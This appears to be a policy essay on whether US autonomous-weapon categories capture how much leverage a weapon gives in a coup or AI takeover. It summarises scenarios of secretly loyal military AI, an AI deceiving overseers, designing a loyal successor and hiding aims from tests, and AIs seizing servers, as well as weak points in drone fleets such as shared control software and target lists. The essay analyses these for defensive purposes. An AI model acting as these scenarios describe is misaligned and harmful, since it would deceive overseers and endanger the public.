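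Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, except for the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, though the official may not have had such old systems in mind. The statement is a weak safeguard because it was a reply to a reporter, the official did not define "critical", and no clause of Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. Having a human in the loop also would not settle who that human answers to. On the day Bloomberg published, the Pentagon also announced what its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, with human judgment at the centre of each targeting decision. Such a network could give network-level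 leverage even if a person made every decision.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would concentrate

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, and gave it the job of building and providing autonomous and robotic systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The published plans describe something narrower than one headquarters in charge of the country's armed drones, which is what the name suggests.

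The US armed services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commanders, most of whom are responsible for a region of the world, use them in operations. The planned command would mainly do the first job. The two officials in charge of setting it up, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October 19 letter that combatant commanders must be able to "wield" the new systems in combat and that each theatre should build its own mix (quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). According to Liang, a Senate committee's version of the command would divide the work similarly, handling training, doctrine and the supply of forces but employing those forces "through other combatant commands". Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service would also set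 up its own component command.

If the plan holds, firing authority would stay spread among several regional commanders, so the new commander could not order every American drone into the air. That would be an obstacle to anyone who wanted to use the whole fleet at once. Control would be concentrated over what the fleets have in common, and much of this concentration has already begun. West and Strasiser now lead an office called the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the services must follow the office's direction when they buy and fund unmanned systems, and the office sets and enforces joint technical standards. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* reports that those standards include a universal command-and-control interface and that the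 office can halt the fielding of any system that is not ready for production.

A shared interface has military value because a unit can take over another unit's drones without new equipment, but it would also help an intruder. If the Pacific and European fleets accept commands in the same format, an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the other, and a flaw in the standard could make both fail together. The fleets could still use separate keys or networks for each theatre, which could contain much of the damage. Letting theatres choose different drones would also help, provided the drones did not all run the same control software.

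In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the US law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the office to stay small and the military services to keep control of most procurement money. That limits the office's power somewhat, but the firm also expects it to influence funding, testing priorities and force structure for years, even if the command itself never opens.

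Whether the new command opens on time depends partly on Congress. Vincent, who obtained an internal memo on the project, writes that a new unified command requires statutory authorisation. Greenberg Traurig disagrees, citing an existing law that lets the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. On that reading, Congress can withhold money and special buying powers, and the Senate can refuse to confirm the commander, but a vote against the command would not by itself stop it from being created. According to the memo, without new legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

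Support in Congress for such a command looked weak by late 2026. Only the Senate's defence bill would authorise it, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the full Senate had not taken the bill up after a procedural vote failed in July. The bills expire if Congress does not finish a compromise by January 3, 2027. The start-up money is to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion version "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Congress might care who controls the money for autonomous warfare because the sums are large. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its existing autonomous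 warfare group for fiscal year 2027, up from about $226 million, as Inside Government Contracts reports.

These arguments in Washington are about money, speed and who buys what. None of the published plans caps the number of armed drones under one commander or requires a second person to agree before an order goes to a whole fleet.

### Nuclear weapons as the counterexample

The United States does have rules on who may command its nuclear weapons. Their designers worried about accidents, but also that a trained crew, a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might deliberately use a weapon without permission. Pentagon nuclear safety standards therefore call for measures against deliberate arming or launch without a valid order, and list these separately from measures against accidents. Directive 3000.09 has rules against tampering but does not separately list measures against deliberate unauthorized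 use.

Under two-person control, the simplest of the nuclear rules, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain parts of the systems that control it. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must act together to launch, using controls too far apart for one person to reach. Anyone trying to seize control therefore has to recruit or deceive at least one other person at every step.

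Coded locks are meant to stop someone who has captured a weapon from using it. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for US nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which sat on allied bases under light American guard. The locks, known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which the weapon's guards do not hold. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. An intruder who seizes a bunker full of locked bombs therefore has them but cannot use them, while one who captures the control program of 500 drones may gain both possession and use of the drones at once.

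The third element is a policy of human control. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings and assessments that reach the president, which is where network-level leverage would lie. The Senate committee's bill, as Liang describes it, would be stronger in that it would write a prohibition into law, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

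If nuclear missiles were categorized only by what their operators do in an engagement, they would be close to semi-autonomous, because people choose the targets in advance and the missile flies to them. The government still supervises them closely, based on how much harm their controller could do and who might wrongly gain control. The nuclear rules therefore support the reply in principle, since a second set of rules can cover what a weapon's category misses. For the reply to hold for drones, they would need comparable rules, which don't yet exist.

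Even under the nuclear rules, the president alone can order a launch, and no other official has a legal veto. Two-person control binds the crews and custodians, but a president who wanted to misuse the arsenal would have valid authority to unlock it. The only obstacle to a takeover from the presidency would be the willingness of people further down to refuse orders.

Applying the nuclear rules to drones would also be difficult. The United States keeps a few thousand nuclear warheads under constant guard and has not used one in war since 1945, while armies may use up thousands of small drones in a week. A drone that needs a code sent by radio is useless once an enemy jams the signal. Adding a second operator for each drone would cancel much of the reduction in staff that makes drone teams attractive. A second person's approval for orders and updates that reach a whole fleet would be much easier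 to arrange, because such orders are rarer than single strikes, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

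## How accounts of takeover use armed force

A president who wanted to misuse the nuclear arsenal would need other people to carry out the orders, and so would anyone trying to seize or keep power with ordinary forces. Those people might refuse, and several theories of takeover describe what would happen if machines did their work instead. Other theories start with an AI that commands no weapons. The theories differ on how much armed force a takeover needs and how its leaders would gain control of that force, so they also differ on how much a rule on weapons could prevent.

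### Coups that don't need soldiers to agree

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They start from the fact that nobody can take or hold a country alone. Plotters need soldiers to occupy the ministries and guard the roads, and afterwards they need officials, police and technicians to run the state. Any of these people can refuse, warn the government or change sides, so even a dictator has to keep many of them content. If AI systems could do most of this work, plotters would need only systems that obeyed them, and soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part.

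Such systems could be openly or secretly loyal to a particular person or group. A head of government might openly demand military AI that follows his personal orders, lawful or not. Other officials could at least see the demand and object before the weapons arrived. A secret loyalty would be trained into a model that otherwise behaves normally. The armed forces might test the model, approve it and install it in thousands of drones without learning whom it would obey in a crisis. A few people with access to training at one AI company could do this, which would give them leverage over all the drones running the model. An AI that helped build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

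All this depends on AI that can replace people much more fully than it does now. A small attack drone in Ukraine still typically needs several people, any of whom could refuse. The theory is about what would happen once machines could replace both the crews and the staff behind them.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones would give the AI an opportunity it might not have found alone. A safeguard against coups by people may therefore also help prevent takeover by AI.

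### What soldiers expect of each other

A coup can succeed without most of the army if it has enough force to take the capital and other units stay in their barracks or join in. *Seizing Power*, Singh's 2014 book on military coups, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best move depends on what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

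A simplified game shows why expectations matter. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that a coup will succeed. Let *b* be what the officer gains by backing a coup that succeeds, and *c* what the officer loses by backing one that fails, both compared with staying loyal. A self-interested officer joins if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the officer joins when success looks more likely than not. If the loss is nine times the gain, the officer joins only when *p* is above 90 percent.

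But *p* depends on the other officers, who are making the same calculation. Officers are safest doing what they expect the rest to do, whether that is joining the coup or staying loyal. Plotters may therefore be able to make a coup succeed by convincing officers that its success is certain.

Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He found a strong correlation between success and the ability of military actors to project control. In his *Australian Outlook* review of the book, Mitchell Sutton rates the data highly and notes that most of the case studies rest on original research in Ghana. The correlation doesn't prove that projecting control decides the outcome, because plotters with more friends in the officer corps may be both more likely to win and better able to project control. The theory does fit the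 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, which is outside the data. Anderson (2016) recommended the book that evening, while the outcome was still open. The plotters made a state television presenter read out their statement, but the president reached a private channel by video call and showed the country that he was still free, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

Singh's data end long before armed drones could make up a large part of an army. Drones with a fixed loyalty would change the game because the side they take doesn't depend on who seems to be winning. Suppose a country has 100 units of equal strength, and a coup succeeds if 50 of them back it. Plotters who start with five units have to win over 45 more commanders. If 40 of the other units are drones that obey the plotters, the plotters need only five more commanders, and seeing the drones move will raise everyone's estimate of *p*.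 If 45 are such drones, the plotters don't need any more commanders.

By the same arithmetic, drones can also protect a government. If the 40 drone units reliably refused unlawful orders, the plotters would need 50 of the other 60 units, and few officers would expect them to get that many. The outcome depends on whom the drones obey and whether officers know it. A secret loyalty doesn't change officers' expectations until it is revealed, so plotters would want to reveal it suddenly, when no one had time to respond.

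Plotters might also win without commanding any drones. If officers learn from shared command software where other units are and what they are doing, whoever controls that software can make it appear to each commander that neighbouring units have already joined the coup. This network-level control influences people's decisions, so it would work even on an entirely human army.

### States that stop needing soldiers

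Governments could stop depending on soldiers without anyone plotting a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, a state that wanted to raise a motivated army from the general population had a reason to offer schooling and political rights.

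Some accounts of takeover describe two ways that police, intelligence services and armed forces make a government depend on its people. The government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automation weakens both kinds of dependence. Revolution has also historically been the population's last resort, but a state with good enough AI surveillance might find and stop unrest before it grew large enough to matter.

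Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate their armed forces. A country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind rivals that rely on machines. AI systems also don't build rival power bases or defy orders out of personal conviction, as long as their owners can control them. A defence minister could reasonably want such reliable forces, but they would replace soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

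Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone grabbing power, even if each AI system does exactly what its owners asked. In the milder version of their scenario, crime falls, public services improve and people still vote, but the state has less and less need to respond to them. In the harsher version, the state comes to treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil. These states depend less on taxes, and their citizens take less part in politics. But they still need soldiers, and they spend some of their wealth keeping the military loyal. The comparison therefore supports the argument about taxes better than the argument about soldiers. No state has yet governed without human forces, so there is no direct evidence of how such a state would behave.

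Human soldiers are also an uneven safeguard, since governments have carried out genocides with human forces. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge such atrocities but reply that even the worst systems relied on people, which gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. This reply implies that soldiers limit how long a terrible government can last, which is a weaker claim than that they prevent one.

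*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and other gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters for armed forces because a partly automated army still depends on some people. If progress stopped after an army had replaced its infantry but not its mechanics, the government would have fewer people to satisfy and could buy their loyalty more cheaply, but it could not ignore the mechanics.

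### The military build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI gains control of armed force with the government's full cooperation. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional US company, suspect that a model called Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

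Because the new AI does superbly on tests and the US is racing China, the US government uses it throughout the military and to advise policymakers. The AI cites the race to argue for a larger role, which officials already want to give it, and its remaining opponents lose credibility. The government then has the AI direct a rapid industrial build-up that produces large numbers of robots. China arms itself with its own AI, and the two countries' systems strike a bargain with each other behind a peace agreement. Eventually the AI releases a biological weapon that kills most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

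The arms race helps the AI in this story more than any weapon it commands, because it gives officials a reason to hand over factories and authority. The AI doesn't need to break out of its data centre. Agent-4 appears loyal, so it keeps gaining responsibility and gets to design its own successor. Deceived officials approve each step, and the AI uses drones against people only after it has in effect won.

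The scenario illustrates how a takeover could happen, and it requires many steps to all turn out in the AI's favor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that it is roughly the course of events they think most likely, though their median dates for human-level AI are somewhat later than the scenario's. They also wrote another ending, which branches off at the same committee vote, in which people remain in control.

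### Takeover without granted authority

Some writers think a capable enough AI could take over even if no official ever gave it a weapon. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed.

Earlier accounts of AI takeover often assumed an AI far more intelligent than people. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, as Karnofsky summarizes it, such an AI could break into software around the world, manipulate people, and quickly and cheaply build weapons of its own design that could defeat human armies. Karnofsky's own argument requires only a very large number of AIs that can each do the work of a skilled person at a computer.

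He estimates those numbers from computing power. Suppose training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The same amount of computing could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more.

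People could still switch off the servers, and Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and factories. They might use persuasion, blackmail or promises to recruit people who would rent the property in their own names. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could design weapons, build military equipment, or break into computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Once the AIs had enough destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

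AI systems that already ran many drones could defend such a base from the start. Karnofsky expects AI to be given military work of this kind over time, but writes that the danger doesn't depend on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a sufficiently capable AI could get people to do its physical work until it had machines of its own.

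Karnofsky calls his account of these routes "necessarily speculative". His estimate of the number of AI copies assumes that one organisation could use all of its training hardware to run them. A takeover would also require a huge number of copies to stay coordinated without anyone raising the alarm in time, although he replies that people in revolutions go from calm to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win. His argument is hard to refute step by step, because the AIs need only one route to work and he doesn't claim that they would use any particular one.

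If he is right, keeping AI out of weapons would not be enough to prevent a takeover. It could still slow one down, since the AIs would have to build, buy or steal the force they lacked. Their ability to take over other people's equipment would depend partly on how well armed forces protect their networks and software updates, so access to these matters even for an AI that nobody has put in charge of anything.

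### Fuel, parts and repairs

One of the objections Karnofsky hears most often is to ask how AI could be dangerous without a body. Machines might win the fighting and still be unable to hold power for long. Drones use up batteries, fuel and ammunition, and their parts wear out. People mine the metals, make the chips, drive the trucks and repair the power lines. If enough of these workers stopped work, the drones would stop too. Whoever ruled through the drones would therefore still need the consent of drivers and mechanics, even if they no longer needed that of soldiers.

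One answer is that a coup may be over before supplies run out. The plotters need their drones to work only until rivals give up, which could take just days, and existing stocks might last that long. Singh's theory suggests that people become much less willing to resist openly once they believe the outcome is certain. Mechanics would also have to coordinate a strike, because one who stops work alone takes a large risk and changes very little.

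People can also keep a machine army running without wanting it to win, because they need the wages, fear punishment or do not know whom they are serving. Dictators have long relied on such workers, and an AI that hid behind a company or a government could too. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs recruit human allies, assumes that some people would help knowingly.

The dependence could also shrink as robots take over mining, manufacturing and repair. In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after a long build-up of robots, which suggests that Kokotajlo and his co-authors take the problem seriously. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour across the economy as well as in the security forces, in which case the mechanics would lose their leverage for the same reason as the soldiers.

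The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which an AI tries to kill or disable most people soon, with machines like today's, because the AI would destroy its own supply chain. It is much weaker against a coup by people, who could run the economy afterwards as other dictators have. An AI that still needed workers would have to keep them alive and working, which would limit what it could do to them but wouldn't stop it from ruling them.

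### Comparing the accounts

The table shows what each account assumes about armed force. Singh's theory is about coups by people without AI, so it serves as a baseline.

| Account | Weapons needed | Whose consent it bypasses | Authority granted or taken | Must machines select targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | A few units, if others expect them to win | The government's; hesitant officers go along with the apparent winner | Taken | No |
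| *AI-enabled coups* | Enough to take the capital and deter other units | Soldiers and officials who might refuse | Granted openly to a leader, or taken through secret loyalties | Not if the plotters can choose the targets |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Much of a state's police and military, over many years | Soldiers and police, and eventually citizens | Granted in small lawful steps | Not necessarily; replacing the people who could refuse matters more |
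| Kokotajlo | Large AI-directed forces and a robot industry | At first nobody's, because deceived officials agree; in the end everyone's | Granted | Probably, for the drones that hunt survivors |
| Cold Takes | None at first; later, whatever the AIs can build or break into | The owners of servers and equipment | Taken | Only if the AIs fight with armed machines |

Machine target selection matters less in these accounts than the attention to "killer robots" might suggest. A coup has few main targets, and they are mostly fixed sites such as a palace, a broadcaster and some barracks, so a handful of plotters could approve each one. The plotters would need drones that choose their own targets mainly if the coup didn't succeed quickly, because they could not approve every shot in a week of street fighting across several cities.

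An AI acting for itself, by contrast, may have no human operator it can trust to approve an attack. Its armed machines would then have to select targets themselves or take them from other software. But some of the most damaging methods in these accounts don't require a weapon to select targets. A pathogen spreads from person to person, and an intruder who shuts down an army's drones doesn't need to fire at anything.

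## Where category and leverage come apart

The main argument against relying on the categories starts from the observation that plotters could carry out a whole coup with semi-autonomous weapons by approving each of the few main targets themselves. A weapon's category depends mostly on who selects the target in an engagement, but its value in a takeover depends on how many other weapons obey the same person or program, where those weapons get their information, and who could stop them. Any of these can change while the same person goes on selecting the targets, so an official who knows only a weapon's category knows little about the leverage it gives.

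So far the argument shows only that category and leverage can differ. The categories could still track leverage fairly well if the weapons that select their own targets were also the ones that armed forces bought in large numbers and controlled centrally. We can find out only by comparing cases, which requires a way to measure leverage.

### Five measures of leverage

One measure is how many weapons would act on a single order from one person or program without anyone else having to agree. For an operator who directs fifty drones, that number is fifty.

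Far more weapons can share one model or update channel than any one operator directs. If fifty operators direct ten drones each and all 500 drones run the same recognition model, a flaw or hidden instruction in that model reaches all 500. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this point about accidents. He defines damage potential as the harm a misbehaving weapon could do before a person could correct it. For a single weapon, this depends on its ordnance, speed, range and ammunition, the kind of target it attacks, and the delay before someone steps in. Since a software flaw in one copy is probably present in every other copy, he argues that militaries must also consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of that type operating at once. A hostile controller could usually do more harm than an accident, because the controller can choose the targets and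 the timing.

People or programs that can change the target list also have leverage, because they can direct weapons they don't command. They have less leverage if someone else checks each change against separate evidence.

The number of people who must cooperate is the number whose refusal would stop the operation. A person who approves 500 strikes counts once. Someone the plotters could replace within minutes hardly counts.

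The last measure is how quickly someone can revoke the controller's authority, counted from when the weapons begin to act wrongly until they stop. This includes the time people need to notice the problem. Fast revocation does not help in a coup if only the plotters can order it.

The categories partly cover two of these measures. A semi-autonomous weapon needs at least one person to cooperate by selecting targets, and an operator-supervised weapon must let a person stop it in time. The number of weapons, their shared software and access to the target list don't affect the category. The five measures can't be combined into a single score, because a large fleet that needs hundreds of willing people may be less useful to plotters than a small one that needs only one.

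### A ship's gun and a theatre's target list

The table applies the measures to the Phalanx gun and two hypothetical systems. One is a swarm of 500 drones under one operator, and the other is software that draws up targets for every unit in a theatre of war while a person approves each strike.

| | Ship's defence gun | Swarm of 500 drones | Theatre-wide targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its targeting instructions | Each weapon semi-autonomous; the software perhaps in no category |
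| Weapons under one decision-maker | One or a few | 500 | None by direct command, but the list guides every unit |
| Weapons sharing software | All guns with the same version | All 500 | All that take targets from the list |
| Who can change the targets | The crew, through the gun's settings | The operator, or whoever controls the program | Analysts, commanders and the software |
| People who must cooperate | Each ship's crew | One | Many, though few may see the raw evidence |
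| Revoking authority | Quick, by hand | Depends on the radio link | Slow, because units must first learn that the list is false |

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, notes that the Phalanx can search for a threat, detect it, evaluate it, track it, fire, and check whether it has destroyed the target, all on its own. She leaves such weapons out of her analysis because acts of self-defence don't involve an elaborate targeting process beforehand. The lack of such a process also means the gun has no target list that an outsider could alter. Anyone who wanted to use these guns in a takeover would have to capture the ships and their crews one ship at a time, and the guns could then hit only what came close. A corrupted update to the guns' shared software could disable them on many ships at once, but that would help a foreign enemy with missiles more than it would help plotters in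 a capital.

The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, or C-RAM, is a similar system on land that protects bases from incoming rounds, but it falls in a different category. Scharre writes that its radars find and track each round, and that the system marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. In theory it could complete an engagement by itself, but a person verifies each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. That makes C-RAM semi-autonomous, while the Phalanx in its automatic mode is autonomous. Neither would give a plotter much leverage, since each defends one place against incoming attacks.

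The opposite mismatch arises when militaries produce target lists. Ekelhof studied how NATO forces do this, using their doctrine, targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences. Analysts work out how the enemy's systems fit together, which can take months, and use this to identify candidate targets. Staff check the intelligence behind each candidate and whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Working groups review the candidates, and a board that includes legal and political advisers presents them to the commander, who approves or rejects them. Approved targets go to particular units, which plan the attacks.

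Most of the selection is therefore over before a pilot takes off. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night. The pilot flies within range of the coordinates, a computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not see the target, gather intelligence about it or judge whether the strike is legal. Under the US definitions the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because people chose what it would hit. But if someone had slipped a false entry into the list, this pilot would have had almost no chance of noticing.

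Software can take over much of the work that comes before such a flight. Ekelhof reported in 2018 that watching one drone's video feed took at least three technicians, and that analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the footage. Armed forces could not hire enough people to close that gap, so they turned to programs that sort the video. She expected programs that suggest targets to come next. She argues that software that affects which targets reach the approved list, or what people see of the battlefield, "can be just as influential, potentially even more so" than software that releases weapons. She infers this from how the process works and did not measure it. Her reasoning is sound, because a false entry reaches every unit that works from the list, whereas the harm a faulty weapon can do is limited by its ammunition.

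If a program drew up the target list for a whole theatre and a person approved each strike, every missile, bomb and drone could count as semi-autonomous. The program might have no category, yet whoever controlled it could direct much of the force. Bondar and Mande write in their CSIS paper that "the locus of lethal decisionmaking is not the thing that flies", and they object that people still categorize a weapon by looking at the drone or munition.

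Ekelhof's account also offers some support for the categories. She calls control over targeting "distributed" because many people make critical decisions at different points. Someone who wanted to add a parliament building to the target list would have to get it past analysts, lawyers, a board and a commander. This can be a strong safeguard, and it means that software at the centre of the process gives less leverage than its position suggests. But the safeguard works only if those people examine the evidence separately. If they all rely on the same program's summary, just as many people may still approve each target even though hardly any of them have looked at the video.

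The stage at which people exercise control also matters. In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the Dutch "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control by planning the attack, as too permissive. They are asking what should count as meaningful human control, but their criticism also applies to takeovers. If all the control lies with the planners, plotters need to win over only them, and nobody later in the process can refuse.

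The gun and C-RAM give about the same leverage but fall in different categories. The targeting software would give far more leverage than the gun, even though each weapon it guided would stay in a milder category. Both conditions for tracking therefore fail in these cases. But a few cases don't establish a pattern, particularly when one is hypothetical.

### How much human consent protects

A defender of the categories can reply that they track whether a person must agree to each use of force, which matters in every coup. Someone has to choose the target of a semi-autonomous weapon and can refuse to do so, but nobody has that chance once an autonomous weapon is active.

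Scharre supports this reply by comparing four weapons that hunt enemy radars. He imagines that all four have the same seeker and the same fault of mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, a semi-autonomous missile, flies for about four and a half minutes with a narrow field of view, so it can do little harm before the operator notices and stops firing more of them. The Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but each one can hit only a single target. The other two weapons are hypothetical versions of a reusable drone that carries several missiles. The version that needs a person's approval before each shot is about as limited as the HARM, while the version that doesn't can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

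Removing the person who approves the drone's shots makes the drone more dangerous. So, other things being equal, a weapon in a stricter category gives more leverage to an intruder or to an AI with its own aims. The difference is smaller for a plotter who is already the operator, because that person would approve the shots anyway.

People protect against such failures partly because they can ignore an order that makes no sense. In Scharre's examples, a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces may suspect an enemy trick, and one who is given his own base's coordinates as a target may assume they are a mistake. People also differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at once. Scharre compares the person in the loop to the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market. Each engagement waits for a separate decision, which keeps one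 failure from causing many.

That protection depends on people judging separately. In a hypothetical case, a false target appears on the screens of 100 operators, each with a 10 percent chance of noticing the error. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them notices is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. But if they all rely on the same false picture and their errors are fully correlated, either all of them notice or none do, and the chance that none do is 90 percent.

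Even a little dependence between the operators' errors greatly raises the chance that nobody notices. If their errors are fully correlated on 5 percent of occasions and independent on the rest, that chance is about 4.5 percent, some 1,700 times higher than with full independence. The category is the same in every version, because 100 people approve the use of 100 semi-autonomous weapons. Real operators may notice more or less often than one time in ten, and experiments would have to measure how often. An operator who does notice can hold back only one weapon and would still have to warn the others.

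Another weakness of the reply is that it relies on the number of consents required rather than the number of people who must give them. One operator can select targets 500 times, or once for a formation that 500 drones will attack. If that operator is loyal to the plotters and controls the whole fleet, they don't need to persuade anyone else to fire. A semi-autonomous fleet of this kind needs fewer willing people than an autonomous fleet divided among twenty commanders. The category would be a better guide if armed forces kept roughly one operator for each weapon, but that would defeat much of the point of drone teams.

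Militaries have mixed incentives to keep a person involved. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* notes that requiring an operator to authorise each attack would stop a weapon from engaging on its own but would give up the advantage of autonomy. However, the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says militaries have a reason to keep someone in the process as a fail-safe, because autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops much faster than weapons that wait for people. One person who can stop the whole fleet may be enough to guard against such accidents, but plotters would then have only that person to win over.

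### Armed swarms as the middle case

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions. It has many weapons, unlike the gun, and the directive plainly applies to it, unlike the targeting software. The Arms Control Association warns that small, stealthy or very low-flying swarms are hard to detect and could allow surprise attacks that disarm an opponent. The association is concerned with war between states, but plotters would also benefit from disarming their opponents before anyone could react.

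New targeting instructions can change a swarm's category without changing how many weapons one person controls, as with the 500 drones on the directive's flow chart. But the category does reflect what happens when the swarm loses contact with its operator, which is one part of its leverage.

Scharre distinguishes three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle for that situation. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" one looks for new targets and attacks them. In this last case the stricter category does coincide with authority that is harder to revoke, because a fail-deadly swarm counts as autonomous and jamming its radio link would not stop it.

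A radio link can also make drones easier to hack, and Scharre mentions that a military might cut it deliberately for that reason. An intruder who captured the control program could redirect a linked, semi-autonomous swarm in flight but could not reach an autonomous swarm that flew without a link. Scharre notes that malware could still get in earlier, for example during maintenance. But an intruder who arrives after take-off would gain more from the semi-autonomous swarm, which is in the milder category. An AI already running on board the drones would gain more from the autonomous swarm, which is in the stricter category, because nobody could call it back.

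A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how scale affects supervision. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes two engagements a minute and its operator needs 30 seconds to override it. If it starts attacking the wrong things, it makes one engagement before the operator stops it. If 500 such weapons fail together and one command stops them all, they make 500 engagements in the same 30 seconds. The total is the number of weapons times the engagement rate of each times the delay.

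The result is much worse if the operator has to stop the weapons one at a time. At 30 seconds each, the operator would take more than four hours to reach the last one. If each weapon carried four missiles, the swarm would fire 1,994 of its 2,000 before the operator had finished. A single stop command is safer if the weapons malfunction, but it gives whoever holds it control over the whole swarm. An intruder could use it to ground all 500 weapons when the government needed them.

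The definition of an operator-supervised weapon may be sensitive to scale, because it depends on how much damage is unacceptable. Commanders might accept the risk of one mistaken strike but not of 500. If officials applied the definition to the swarm as a whole, they could conclude that it was not operator-supervised and deny it the exemptions for supervised weapons. This counts in the categories' favour, but it depends on officials treating the swarm as a single weapon system, which the directive does not require. It also would not affect a semi-autonomous swarm, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains no limit on damage.

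### Would safeguards against malfunction stop a takeover?

Another reply is that existing safeguards would apply to a takeover because it would be an unintended engagement, but only some takeovers fit that definition well. It fits a takeover in which an AI turns weapons on people whom no commander or operator meant to attack, but it fits poorly when a commander orders a coup or when the takeover only keeps loyal weapons from firing. Even where the definition fits, the safeguards might fail, because engineers designed most of them to catch malfunctions and keep out intruders.

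Testing is the clearest example. A malfunction appears whenever the conditions that cause it arise, so enough realistic tests will often reveal it, though Scharre warns that nobody can test every state of a complex system and expects rare failures to occur eventually. But an AI that pursued its own aim could behave well in every test and act only once it was likely to succeed. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* gains authority in much this way. A clean test record is good evidence that a weapon doesn't malfunction often, but much weaker evidence that its software has no hidden aim.

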